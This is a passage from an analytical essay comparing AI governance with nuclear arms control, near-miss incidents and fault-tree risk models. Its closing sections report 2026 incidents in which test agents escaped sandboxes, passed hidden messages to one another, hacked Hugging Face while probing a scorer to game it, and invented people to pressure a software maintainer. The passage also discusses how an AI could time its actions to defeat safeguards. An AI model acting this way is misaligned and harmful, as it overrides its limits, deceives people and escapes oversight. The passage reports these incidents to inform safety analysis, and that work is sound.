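Governments would at least have more time to check a report than in a nuclear alarm, perhaps weeks or months instead of minutes. The first steps on the escalation ladder are also limited, since a mistaken cyberattack might ruin a training run but would not destroy a city. These advantages would shrink if recursive AI self-improvement moved quickly, and they would matter little to a country with few ways to disrupt its rivals' projects. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might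 prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. In that case, a false alarm could lead directly to war.

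## The view that the nuclear comparison misleads

Supporters of restraint, of an American lead and of mutual sabotage all treat the nuclear age as a guide to AI. Other writers think the two technologies are too different for that, and that the comparison is already distorting policy. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for governing AI.

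The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian material to military use. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) was an early objection to copying this model for AI. Critics have since named many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Each difference undermines only the lessons that assume the two are alike in that respect, so a long list of differences does not by itself discredit the comparison.

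### Civilian uses and gradual gains

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argue against borrowing from non-proliferation policy in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They start by noting that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is in weapons. By contrast, most uses of AI will probably be commercial, and many military uses will help people make decisions.

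Klyman and Piliero argue that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology because its peaceful uses can't be separated from its harmful ones. A country can run a power plant without producing bomb-grade material, so the United States has pursued deals in which nearly 50 countries would receive nuclear fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. But an AI system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

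Because of this difference, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is not a sound model for an AI treaty. The nuclear treaty offers countries civilian technology if they give up weapons, which works only if inspectors can tell civilian uses from military ones. That distinction is less clear for nuclear technology than Klyman and Piliero suggest, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors can at least measure the level of enrichment.

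AI's wide civilian use also means that governments would give up more by restricting it. A government can scrap a warhead without losing anything its economy needs, but broad limits on AI could deprive it of new medicines and economic growth. The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only the training of the few most capable models, although these would have civilian uses too.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI rises with its performance, as it does with engines or aircraft carriers. Non-proliferation policy tries to stop countries from crossing a threshold, but ordinary AI progress has no such threshold. Klyman and Piliero add that the advantages of AI do not level off. Once a country can reliably destroy its enemy, more warheads add little,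 which made it easier for Washington and Moscow to accept limits on their arsenals. AI rivals may never both feel they have enough.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they set it aside as an "ambiguous and unproven concept". Leopold Aschenbrenner and the proponents of MAIM argue mainly about superintelligence, so this objection answers them only if superintelligence is impossible or far away. Many people close to the work now think it is near. Garton Ash (2026) reports in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that experts in Silicon Valley expect AI to start training its own successors within a couple of years.

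### Companies, copies and speed

Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. An American president and a Soviet leader could sign a treaty covering every long-range missile their countries owned, but leaders who signed an AI agreement would also need the legal power to make companies obey it. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda, two nuclear policy specialists, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent and harder than building international frameworks. They think the same is true of nuclear weapons, so they too are drawing a lesson from the nuclear case.

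Private ownership complicates an agreement between governments but does not rule it out, since governments regulate companies in every other industry. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of compute, so these two governments could regulate much of the industry.

The ease of copying software is a more serious obstacle to non-proliferation. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can do without. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Advanced chips come closest in AI, but smugglers have taken them into China, and better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same hardware.

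A finished model is even harder to contain. Other governments are likely to notice a shipment of reactors or centrifuges, but anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it openly. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous material. Nuclear weapons have spread to only nine countries in eight decades, but this doesn't show that governments could keep a given level of AI equally scarce, because models can be copied. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls gain time, and that governments should decide how to use it. That time may be worth little if open models slightly behind the best ones are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies.

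All of this concerns models that already exist. Klyman and Piliero accept that hardware restrictions can limit who builds the next generation. If nobody can recall a model after its release, developers have more reason to be careful before releasing it, which supports the argument for restraint.

The speed of AI progress, and uncertainty about where it will end, create a problem for agreements that set numerical limits. Nuclear controls took a long time to set up, and the IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima. Negotiators could spend years on a missile treaty because missiles would still be much the same when they finished. A limit on AI based on today's measure of capability might be out of date before governments ratified it.

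However, this contrast is with the later, more settled nuclear age. Progress in the early years was also fast and uncertain. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and within nine years the United States had tested a weapon a thousand times as powerful. Rapid progress in AI therefore weakens comparisons with the arms control of the 1970s and 1980s much more than comparisons with the 1940s, when governments also had to make policy for weapons whose limits they did not know.

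### No AI Hiroshima and no single launch

Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No comparable event has given governments a shared view of what AI could do, and experts also disagree widely. Garton Ash contrasts Elon Musk with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Musk predicts "an age of amazing abundance" but sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that robots will kill everyone, while Hinton's intuition is that "we're toast".

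Because AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, we cannot infer that fear will make rivals negotiate as it did in the Cold War. But the critics may overrate how much the bombings did for arms control. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control within a year or so of Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, in which neither side used a nuclear weapon against the other. A frightening close call may sometimes be enough to make rivals cooperate, provided governments learn of it.

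AI also does harm differently from nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to a president with sole launch authority, but she says that a model does its damage later, when people use it maliciously on a large scale. Her examples include biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and market manipulation. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay by LaRoche and Panda, who write that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful, general-purpose tool that people can improve.

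Nuclear command and control is a poor guide to preventing misuse of AI. The two-person rule and the permissive action link protect a small number of weapons from misuse by the few people who have access to them. Nobody can impose a two-person rule on millions of users, many of whom may be running their own copies of a model. Deterrence is also less useful against a criminal who is hard to identify among those users than against a government whose cities could be attacked in return.

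But misuse is only one of the dangers. A system might also escape its developers' control inside the company, before any customer had used it. Before deciding to release a model, a company could still require a second opinion or a safety test. Gibbons's objection therefore does not rule out controls inside the laboratory, though they cannot protect people from everything that happens after release.

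### What the critics would compare AI with

Researchers at Cambridge have listed 55 analogies for AI, according to Klyman and Piliero. Electricity is a common choice because it, too, spread through the whole economy. This comparison suggests that governments should expect AI to spread and should regulate it mostly where people use it, in hospitals, banks or weapons. Chakravorti (2026), in *Foreign Policy*, compares AI to nuclear weapons rather than electrification because of its systemic risks, the brinkmanship and speculation of its early years, and the weakness of the institutions around it. Both comparisons can be right, since the first is about where people use AI and the second is about its dangers and politics.

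In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack keep the nuclear comparison but liken AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests far from the war. The damage would spread through the climate and the food supply in ways nobody could fully predict. They see early signs of a similar process in disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken public trust.

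They object to the habit of imagining AI risk as one sudden catastrophe, which they fear will revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the nuclear arms race. If they are right, governments should not treat AI as safe merely because it has not killed large numbers of people. Supporters of restraint can accept this point, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also list accumulating disruption among the routes to catastrophe. But the point does not show that a sudden catastrophe is unlikely. Nuclear winter is also less helpful as a guide to policy, because governments never negotiated a separate way of managing it and instead tried to prevent the war that would cause it.

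Another alternative is to treat AGI as information technology. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, divides military innovations into kinetic ones, which do physical damage directly, and non-kinetic ones, which need other equipment to have a physical effect. AGI would be non-kinetic, like the internet, radio and automation. An AGI attack on a water plant, for example, would work through the plant's own machinery.

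Dumbacher then compares how governments have controlled each group. They signed treaties on aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear fission, some with inspectors. Concern about cyberwarfare led to UN expert reports and voluntary confidence-building measures, while automation led to no international agreement. Arms control has usually depended on tests, numbers or uses that others could observe. Dumbacher doubts that this would be possible with AGI and expects norms and regulation instead.

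The pattern is suggestive, but exceptions in both groups weaken the argument. Dumbacher counts autonomous weapons as kinetic, yet the only control she lists for them is a political declaration. Countries manage radio, which is non-kinetic, through the International Telecommunication Union's binding rules. Her forecast also covers "limited AGI applications", so it has little bearing on a system that could act against its developers' wishes. A poor record on cyberattacks is as much a reason to worry about AI as it is to expect less of governments.

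Horowitz and Kahn prefer ordinary regulation, so they want governments to adapt existing bodies and set standards for each use of AI. Their regulatory models include the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Law of the Sea, which differ greatly in strictness. The Food and Drug Administration makes a company prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. A similar rule for frontier AI models would be far more demanding than voluntary standards and could slow the race considerably.

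Klyman and Piliero look for agreements that restrain what countries do with a technology, since these may last longer than limits on the technology itself, which keeps changing. They also borrow from the oversight of dangerous biological research.

| Precedent | What it restrains | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi, 2015 | Hacking to steal intellectual property | A joint US-Chinese promise to limit AI in influence operations |
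| Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union | Dangerous naval behaviour, such as operating too close | Notice of dangerous AI incidents or of large training runs |
| Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons and military bases in space | Countries answer for catastrophes caused by AI systems they are responsible for |
| Oversight of research on lethal pathogens | Dangerous experiments | Risk assessments in secure facilities before release |

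Promises about behaviour are easier to make than promises to limit capability, but they depend more on good faith. American officials later accused China of breaking the 2015 pledge. Such promises also work only on those who can decide to keep them. They could discourage a government from using AI for propaganda, but they would not restrain a terrorist or an AI system that its developers no longer controlled.

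### Hatz's defence of the comparison

Hatz accepts most of these differences but still thinks the nuclear case is useful. For her review, she searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that linked AI with nuclear technology or policy, then checked the reference lists. The 43 works she kept were all mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly used the nuclear case. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining nuclear history or theory closely enough, works that made no recommendations, and proposals to extend existing law to AI weapons.

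Many of the 43 concern the early years of a new technology. One, by Katja Grace, describes the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret, which had limited or ambiguous success. Zaidi and Dafoe study 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

A second area, security strategy, includes MAIM and O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a plan for countries to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that stay out. Another area is studies of international institutions, which often use the IAEA as a model. Most of the studies that discuss the IAEA also stress its limits, and many propose combining features of several organisations instead. Academics who use the nuclear comparison are thus closer to its critics than the public argument suggests.

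The remaining area is domestic safety regulation. Wasil and colleagues recommend "affirmative safety", a principle of nuclear regulation under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below a set level. Other researchers study the laws that make nuclear operators pay for accidents, or how the industry reports and investigates incidents. Hatz finds this group fairly optimistic.

Her main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even if the two cases are not closely similar, because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, warnings about what fails, and a wider range of policy ideas. Researchers can even learn from a difference, as when they work out why an "IAEA for AI" would struggle.

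Hatz's review shows how people who find the comparison useful apply it, but it cannot show how often the comparison misleads policymakers. A scholar who decided that nuclear history had nothing to teach would be unlikely to write a study that met her criteria. Hatz also acknowledges that there has been only one nuclear age, and it cannot be rerun.

### Which uses survive the differences

Warnings from nuclear history still apply to AI when the cause of the original failure is still present. However easily software spreads, a rival could object to an AI agreement that locked in American dominance, as Moscow apparently objected to the Baruch Plan. Toby Ord's warning about spies becomes stronger, because a thief can copy a finished model. Charles Perrow's theory of accidents began with a privately operated civilian power plant, so private ownership and civilian use don't prevent it from applying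 to AI. Fast progress makes his warning more pressing, since developers have less time to understand one system before they build the next.

Nuclear concepts can still apply to AI if people check again that the conditions behind them hold. The security dilemma requires only rivals who cannot be sure of each other's intentions, and AI does not remove that uncertainty. Second-strike capability transfers less easily because it depends on weapons that can survive an attack and still do unacceptable damage. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, sees value in nuclear concepts, including the taboo on nuclear use. A taboo works best against an act that everyone can recognise. People routinely use AI for ordinary purposes, so a similar norm would have to forbid something much narrower than using AI.

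The argument from policy imagination is hard to refute because its claim is so modest. Niels Bohr and the planners of 1946 showed that serious people could propose international control of a dangerous technology. They failed to achieve it, and whether anyone could remains an open question.

AI's generality, private ownership and ease of copying all count against an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They are less of a problem for domestic safety regulation, because a national regulator can make a private company show that its product is safe before it proceeds, as regulators of drugs and nuclear reactors already do. However, safety is difficult to define for a product with thousands of uses. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) call the analogy "troubled" but still think that people who want to verify limits on AI can learn from nuclear experience.

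The differences between AI and nuclear weapons can also support a gloomier conclusion than most critics draw. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with successful agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and judges it less favourable for cooperation on most of eight dimensions. If these ratings, which are his own judgements, are right, cooperation on AI would be harder to achieve than it was in those cases, but the danger that makes it desirable would be no smaller.

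The critics' complaint about the comparison's political effects is harder for Hatz to answer. Horowitz and Kahn say the comparison inflates hopes of containing AI, puts too much emphasis on weapons and takes effort away from practical regulation. Hatz replies that policymakers already use the comparison, so scholars should keep examining it. Such scrutiny helps only if policymakers pay attention to the qualifications it produces. For example, the two measures in the congressional commission's plan for a new Manhattan Project did not address the leaks and arms race that followed the original.

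## How close the nuclear incidents came to war

The case for restraint in AI depends partly on the claim that luck helped the world avoid nuclear war during the Cold War. If the nuclear incidents nearly led to war, a similar run of accidents with AI could easily end worse, but if they never came close, they suggest that careful people with good safeguards can manage a dangerous technology. Scholars disagree about how close the incidents came, and a few have tried to quantify the danger.

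### Luck or safeguards

Lewis and colleagues list thirteen cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that the world has been lucky. They doubt that deterrence alone explains why nobody used a nuclear weapon, and write that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. They ask how long individuals will keep choosing caution, and whether those in every country with nuclear weapons would do so.

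Benoît Pelopidas, one of the co-authors, later studied the role of luck. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, his project developed a way to identify past incidents in which factors beyond human control prevented a nuclear explosion. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous because leaders who believe they can manage a crisis have less reason to avoid one.

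An episode from the Cuban missile crisis illustrates this idea of luck. On 27 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane lost its way over the Arctic and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* quotes Scott Sagan's judgement that only the discipline of individual pilots still controlled those weapons. By chance, the U-2 left Soviet airspace before the two groups of fighters met.

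The French political scientist Bruno Tertrais disagrees with the luck view. In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), he examined dozens of alleged nuclear crises since 1945, along with 12 technical incidents, and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been responsible and prudent. In his view, the incidents ranged from not so close to very distant. The historian Francis Gavin, in *How Dangerous?* (2020), suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

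The two sides disagree partly about what to call an individual's good decision. When an officer ignores a false alarm, Lewis and colleagues can call it luck and Tertrais can call it human caution. Under either label, the danger of the incident depends on whether another officer in the same post would probably have done the same, and on what would have happened next if the alarm had been acted on.

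### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

The NORAD alarm of November 1979 fits Tertrais's account fairly well. Officers dismissed the false display after comparing it with working sensors. This check was part of their job, so a different shift would probably have reached the same conclusion.

People who stress luck point to Brzezinski's interrupted call to President Carter. According to Kimball, Brzezinski was going to recommend immediate nuclear retaliation. Carter would still have had to agree, and the sensors would still have shown no missiles, but the margin was only minutes.

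The June 1980 alarms are less reassuring about procedure. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs them from declassified records. On 3 June, NORAD reported about three minutes after the first false display that no sensor had detected a launch, and twelve minutes later it assessed the data as false. Nine minutes after that, the Pentagon's duty officer still raised the alert to a threat assessment conference. The paper finds the Senate inquiry's innocent explanation for this too generous, because the officer could have ended the incident much earlier. On 6 June, Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the other command posts had closed their conference. Nobody came close to launching a missile, but checklists had more influence than the sensor evidence.

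The Soviet alarm of September 1983 gives the luck view more support, because an officer other than Petrov might have trusted the computer's warning. Relations were tense, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Petrov had to judge the warning before radar could check it. Lewis and Aghlani add that he had doubts partly because the system could not identify jet trails from the reported missiles.

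But at least three command centres above Petrov would have assessed the alarm, which the computer sent up the chain automatically, before political leaders could act. Experts disagree about Soviet plans, so it is uncertain what those leaders would have done. Bruce Blair believed that launch on warning had become central to those plans, in which case a wrong report from Petrov would have left his superiors only minutes to find the mistake. On another account, Soviet forces expected to absorb the first strike, and leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching any missiles. If so, Petrov made a good decision under pressure but did not single-handedly prevent a war.

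On the available evidence, several more things would have had to go wrong for either alarm to start a war, which supports Tertrais over the popular versions of both stories. But the remaining barriers might still have failed in a severe crisis, when officers and leaders would have been more likely to believe that an attack had begun.

### Putting a number on the risk

In 2008, Hellman, a Stanford engineer, looked for studies of how often nuclear deterrence might fail and found none. He made his own estimate for one path to war, the escalation of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out his four inputs. Hellman counted three events in about 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year. One of the three did, so he put the probability of such an event leading to a crisis at 0.33. He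 assumed a probability of 0.1 to 0.5 that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for that use escalating to full-scale war.

Multiplying the low figures gives 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.02 per cent a year, and the high figures give about 0.5 per cent. This 25-fold difference comes entirely from the last two steps, which have never happened. Baum and colleagues think Hellman should also have used ranges for the first two inputs, since three events are a very small sample. One of the three was only a threat by President Reagan to blockade Cuba again.

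Hellman later estimated the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at roughly 1 per cent a year. He defends the use of close calls by comparing nuclear deterrence to the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crash before July 2000. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began the same way. Before then, an engineer who counted only crashes would have thought the aircraft perfectly safe, despite the danger shown by its tyre failures.

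Hellman also sets limits on the estimate. A risk above 10 per cent a year would be hard to reconcile with 66 years without a nuclear war. A risk below 0.1 per cent would mean present policies could continue for about a thousand years. At the past rate, that period would include about 15 crises on the scale of 1962, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, which is disputed. Hellman reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100, while Kennedy put it between one in three and even. If each of 15 crises carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one war would be 79 per cent. At Bundy's figure of 1 per cent, it would be 14 per cent. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman notes that Vinton Cerf prefers to analyse the risk without numbers.

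Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied the risk that the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what it believed was a counterattack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures would lead to a disaster. In the main branch, a false alarm must lead officers to call a threat assessment conference, the officers must bring in the country's leaders, and the leaders must decide to launch. Other branches cover an alarm that nobody resolves in time during a crisis and a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like the start of a war.

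The model's alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, when each year had either no threat assessment conferences or two. The researchers assumed that crises last 13 to 30 days and most likely occur about once every 50 years. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing different values from the plausible range for each input.

| Estimate | Danger covered | Chance per year |
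|---|---|---|
| Hellman in 2008 | A crisis like that of 1962 becoming a full-scale nuclear war | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman in his later chapter | Major nuclear war from any cause | About 1%, with limits of 0.1% and 10% |
| Barrett and colleagues, main case | A launch on a false alarm at any time | Median 0.9%, mean 2%, 90% range 0.02% to 7% |
| Barrett and colleagues, if only crises are dangerous | A launch on a false alarm during a crisis | Median 0.3%, mean 1%, 90% range 0.001% to 5% |

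The top of the main range is 350 times the bottom. Much of the uncertainty comes from steps that have never led to a launch. For these, Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the number of times the step could have occurred but did not. They know of only one false alarm that led a leader to consider a nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. With one case and no launch, this method gives an average launch probability of one in three. That figure comes mostly from the starting assumption, since one case is very little evidence of how leaders behave. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may be weakest here.

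The model is also based on the assumption that the Russian system works much like the American one, including a readiness to launch before an attack lands. If Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before launching, the model overstates the danger from their side. It could still understate the total danger, because it leaves out many other ways the system could fail.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett modelled 14 routes to nuclear war. Some begin when a government strikes first on purpose, and others when a government wrongly believes it is already under attack. They also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but chose not to calculate a probability because that would require judging how close each incident came to war. They cite Lewis and Tertrais to show how far experts disagree about this.

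### What survival can show

A simple calculation shows that the absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. No nuclear war has occurred in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Laplace's rule, a method for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. This gives an estimate of one war in 79 years, or about 1.3 per cent a year.

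This is close to Hellman's 1 per cent but only weakly confirms it. Both figures draw on the same decades of peace, and Barrett and colleagues use the reasoning behind Laplace's rule in their own model. The rule also treats October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, the same as any other month.

If we count incidents instead of years, the absence of nuclear war only modestly favours Tertrais's view over the luck view. Suppose there were ten serious incidents, each with the same chance of leading to war. If that chance was 1 per cent, the probability of avoiding war in all ten was about 90 per cent (0.99 to the power of ten). If it was 10 per cent, the probability was about 35 per cent. Avoiding war was therefore about 2.6 times as likely under the lower figure.

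Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 72 per cent, while someone who thought the higher figure three times as likely should still slightly prefer it. The record is strong evidence against more extreme claims. If each incident had carried an even chance of war, the probability of surviving all ten would have been about one in a thousand. But the record cannot settle whether the risk was small or moderate, so the dispute depends on the details of each incident.

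### Incidents that share a cause

The calculation also assumes that the ten incidents were independent. If a single shared factor, such as the caution of a generation of leaders, decided all ten outcomes, the probability of surviving all ten would be 99 per cent on the lower figure and 90 per cent on the higher one. Survival would then favour the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

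The truth probably lies between these extremes. Baum and colleagues point out that international tension makes some kinds of false alarm more common, makes officials more likely to believe them, and gives governments more reasons to strike first on purpose.

American warning procedures once made a false high-confidence warning more likely during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account of how NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about Soviet intentions. A positive sign from any two was enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, intelligence might already have provided one, so a single faulty sensor could have triggered the warning. The officers who dismissed the 1979 alarm were working in calmer conditions.

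The incidents of the Cuban missile crisis were also close together. The confrontation with the submarine B-59, the stray U-2 flight and the Soviet shootdown of another U-2 over Cuba all happened on 27 October 1962. Hellman thinks the worst month of the crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk in 66 years. If so, decades of quiet years provide little evidence about whether the world would survive another such month.

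### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived, without accounting for those that did not. If 100 worlds each faced a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war every year, about two would still have had no war after 77 years. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, about 46 would have had none. People in any of these peaceful worlds would see the same record of no nuclear war, and many might conclude that their safeguards had worked.

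In the extreme case where any nuclear war would have killed everyone, nobody could observe a history that contained one. Baum and colleagues conclude that the present risk is probably higher than the historical record alone suggests. The correction for this bias should be smaller if most nuclear wars would leave survivors able to study them, because those survivors would observe a history that included a nuclear war. In that case, the absence of war is still real evidence against a very high risk.

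Bennett describes the known close calls as a biased and incomplete sample, since governments still classify some of the evidence. A fuller list could help establish a minimum level of risk. It would not necessarily support the view that luck prevented war, because each new case might show either luck or a safeguard that worked.

### What can carry over to AI

These percentages don't apply to AI because they depend on missile flight times, the frequency of alarms at NORAD and the number of crises between Washington and Moscow. But AI developers could use the method behind the percentages. They could list the steps that would lead to a disaster, count how often each early step occurs, and ask whether a safeguard or chance stopped the incidents that went furthest.

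A fault tree can help even when the final probability is unreliable. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent a year if one country keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast, and to 0.3 per cent if both do. Those figures may be wrong, but the model still identifies short decision times as an important source of danger. An AI developer could use a fault tree in the same way to find which safeguard most needs a backup.

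The method works only if people record small failures. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages that began inside its computers, although it told Senate investigators that such messages occurred two or three times a year. Officers did log thousands of conferences over signals from outside. A risk estimate based on those logs would have missed the kind of fault that sent bomber crews to their aircraft that June.

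AI makes the method's known weaknesses worse. Barrett and colleagues could assume that warning systems had kept the same basic structure since about 1975. AI developers replace their models within months, so a safe year with one model is weak evidence about its successor. Thousands of copies of a model can also have the same fault, so their failures may share a cause. Rendall and colleagues point out that existing measures of AI capability are imprecise, so a developer may not know when its old estimates no longer apply.

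Fault trees are least reliable when something in the system is trying to defeat the safeguards. Barrett and colleagues treated the timing of terrorist attacks as random, and warned that they might have underestimated the danger because terrorists can choose when to attack. An AI system with aims of its own could also choose when to act. If two safeguards each independently fail one time in 100, both should fail together one time in 10,000. That figure is unreliable if the AI can wait until both are weak or disable them with the same trick.

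## Whether AI companies have comparable accidents and controls

The quality of a fault tree depends on the incidents it is based on, and AI developers have had several serious ones since July 2026. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation from start to finish on their own. Within weeks, Anthropic and a British government institute also reported incidents.

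### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software so that it can decide which safeguards they need. It runs the models as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and leaves out many of the protections it gives to customers, because these would hide what a model can do. In ExploitGym, the test used in this case, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. At least some of those 198 were impossible.

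Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found previously unknown flaws in a service their sandboxes shared, and used the service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate and offline. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators worked for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, collected login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release.

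Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, and most of those in the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so days of hacking did not improve their results.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service,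 and a day later responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way out.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only on 20 July, after an alert about agents that were by then taking over some of its research computers. It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and went public the next day. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything that used this family of models, but it later found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

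### Tests that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of accident later in July. It had set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within about an hour.

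OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found four incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems without having to break out of the test environment.

Confusion about whether they were in a test does not fully explain these models' behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but the reasons it gave did not support this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Anthropic's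 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

In November 1979, NORAD officers had to establish that an attack shown on their screens was only a simulation. Mythos 5 made the opposite error, treating something real as a simulation. This error is harder to correct, because a model that can convince itself that nothing is real can justify ignoring almost any boundary.

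### How the incidents compare

| | NORAD, June 1980 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | AISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
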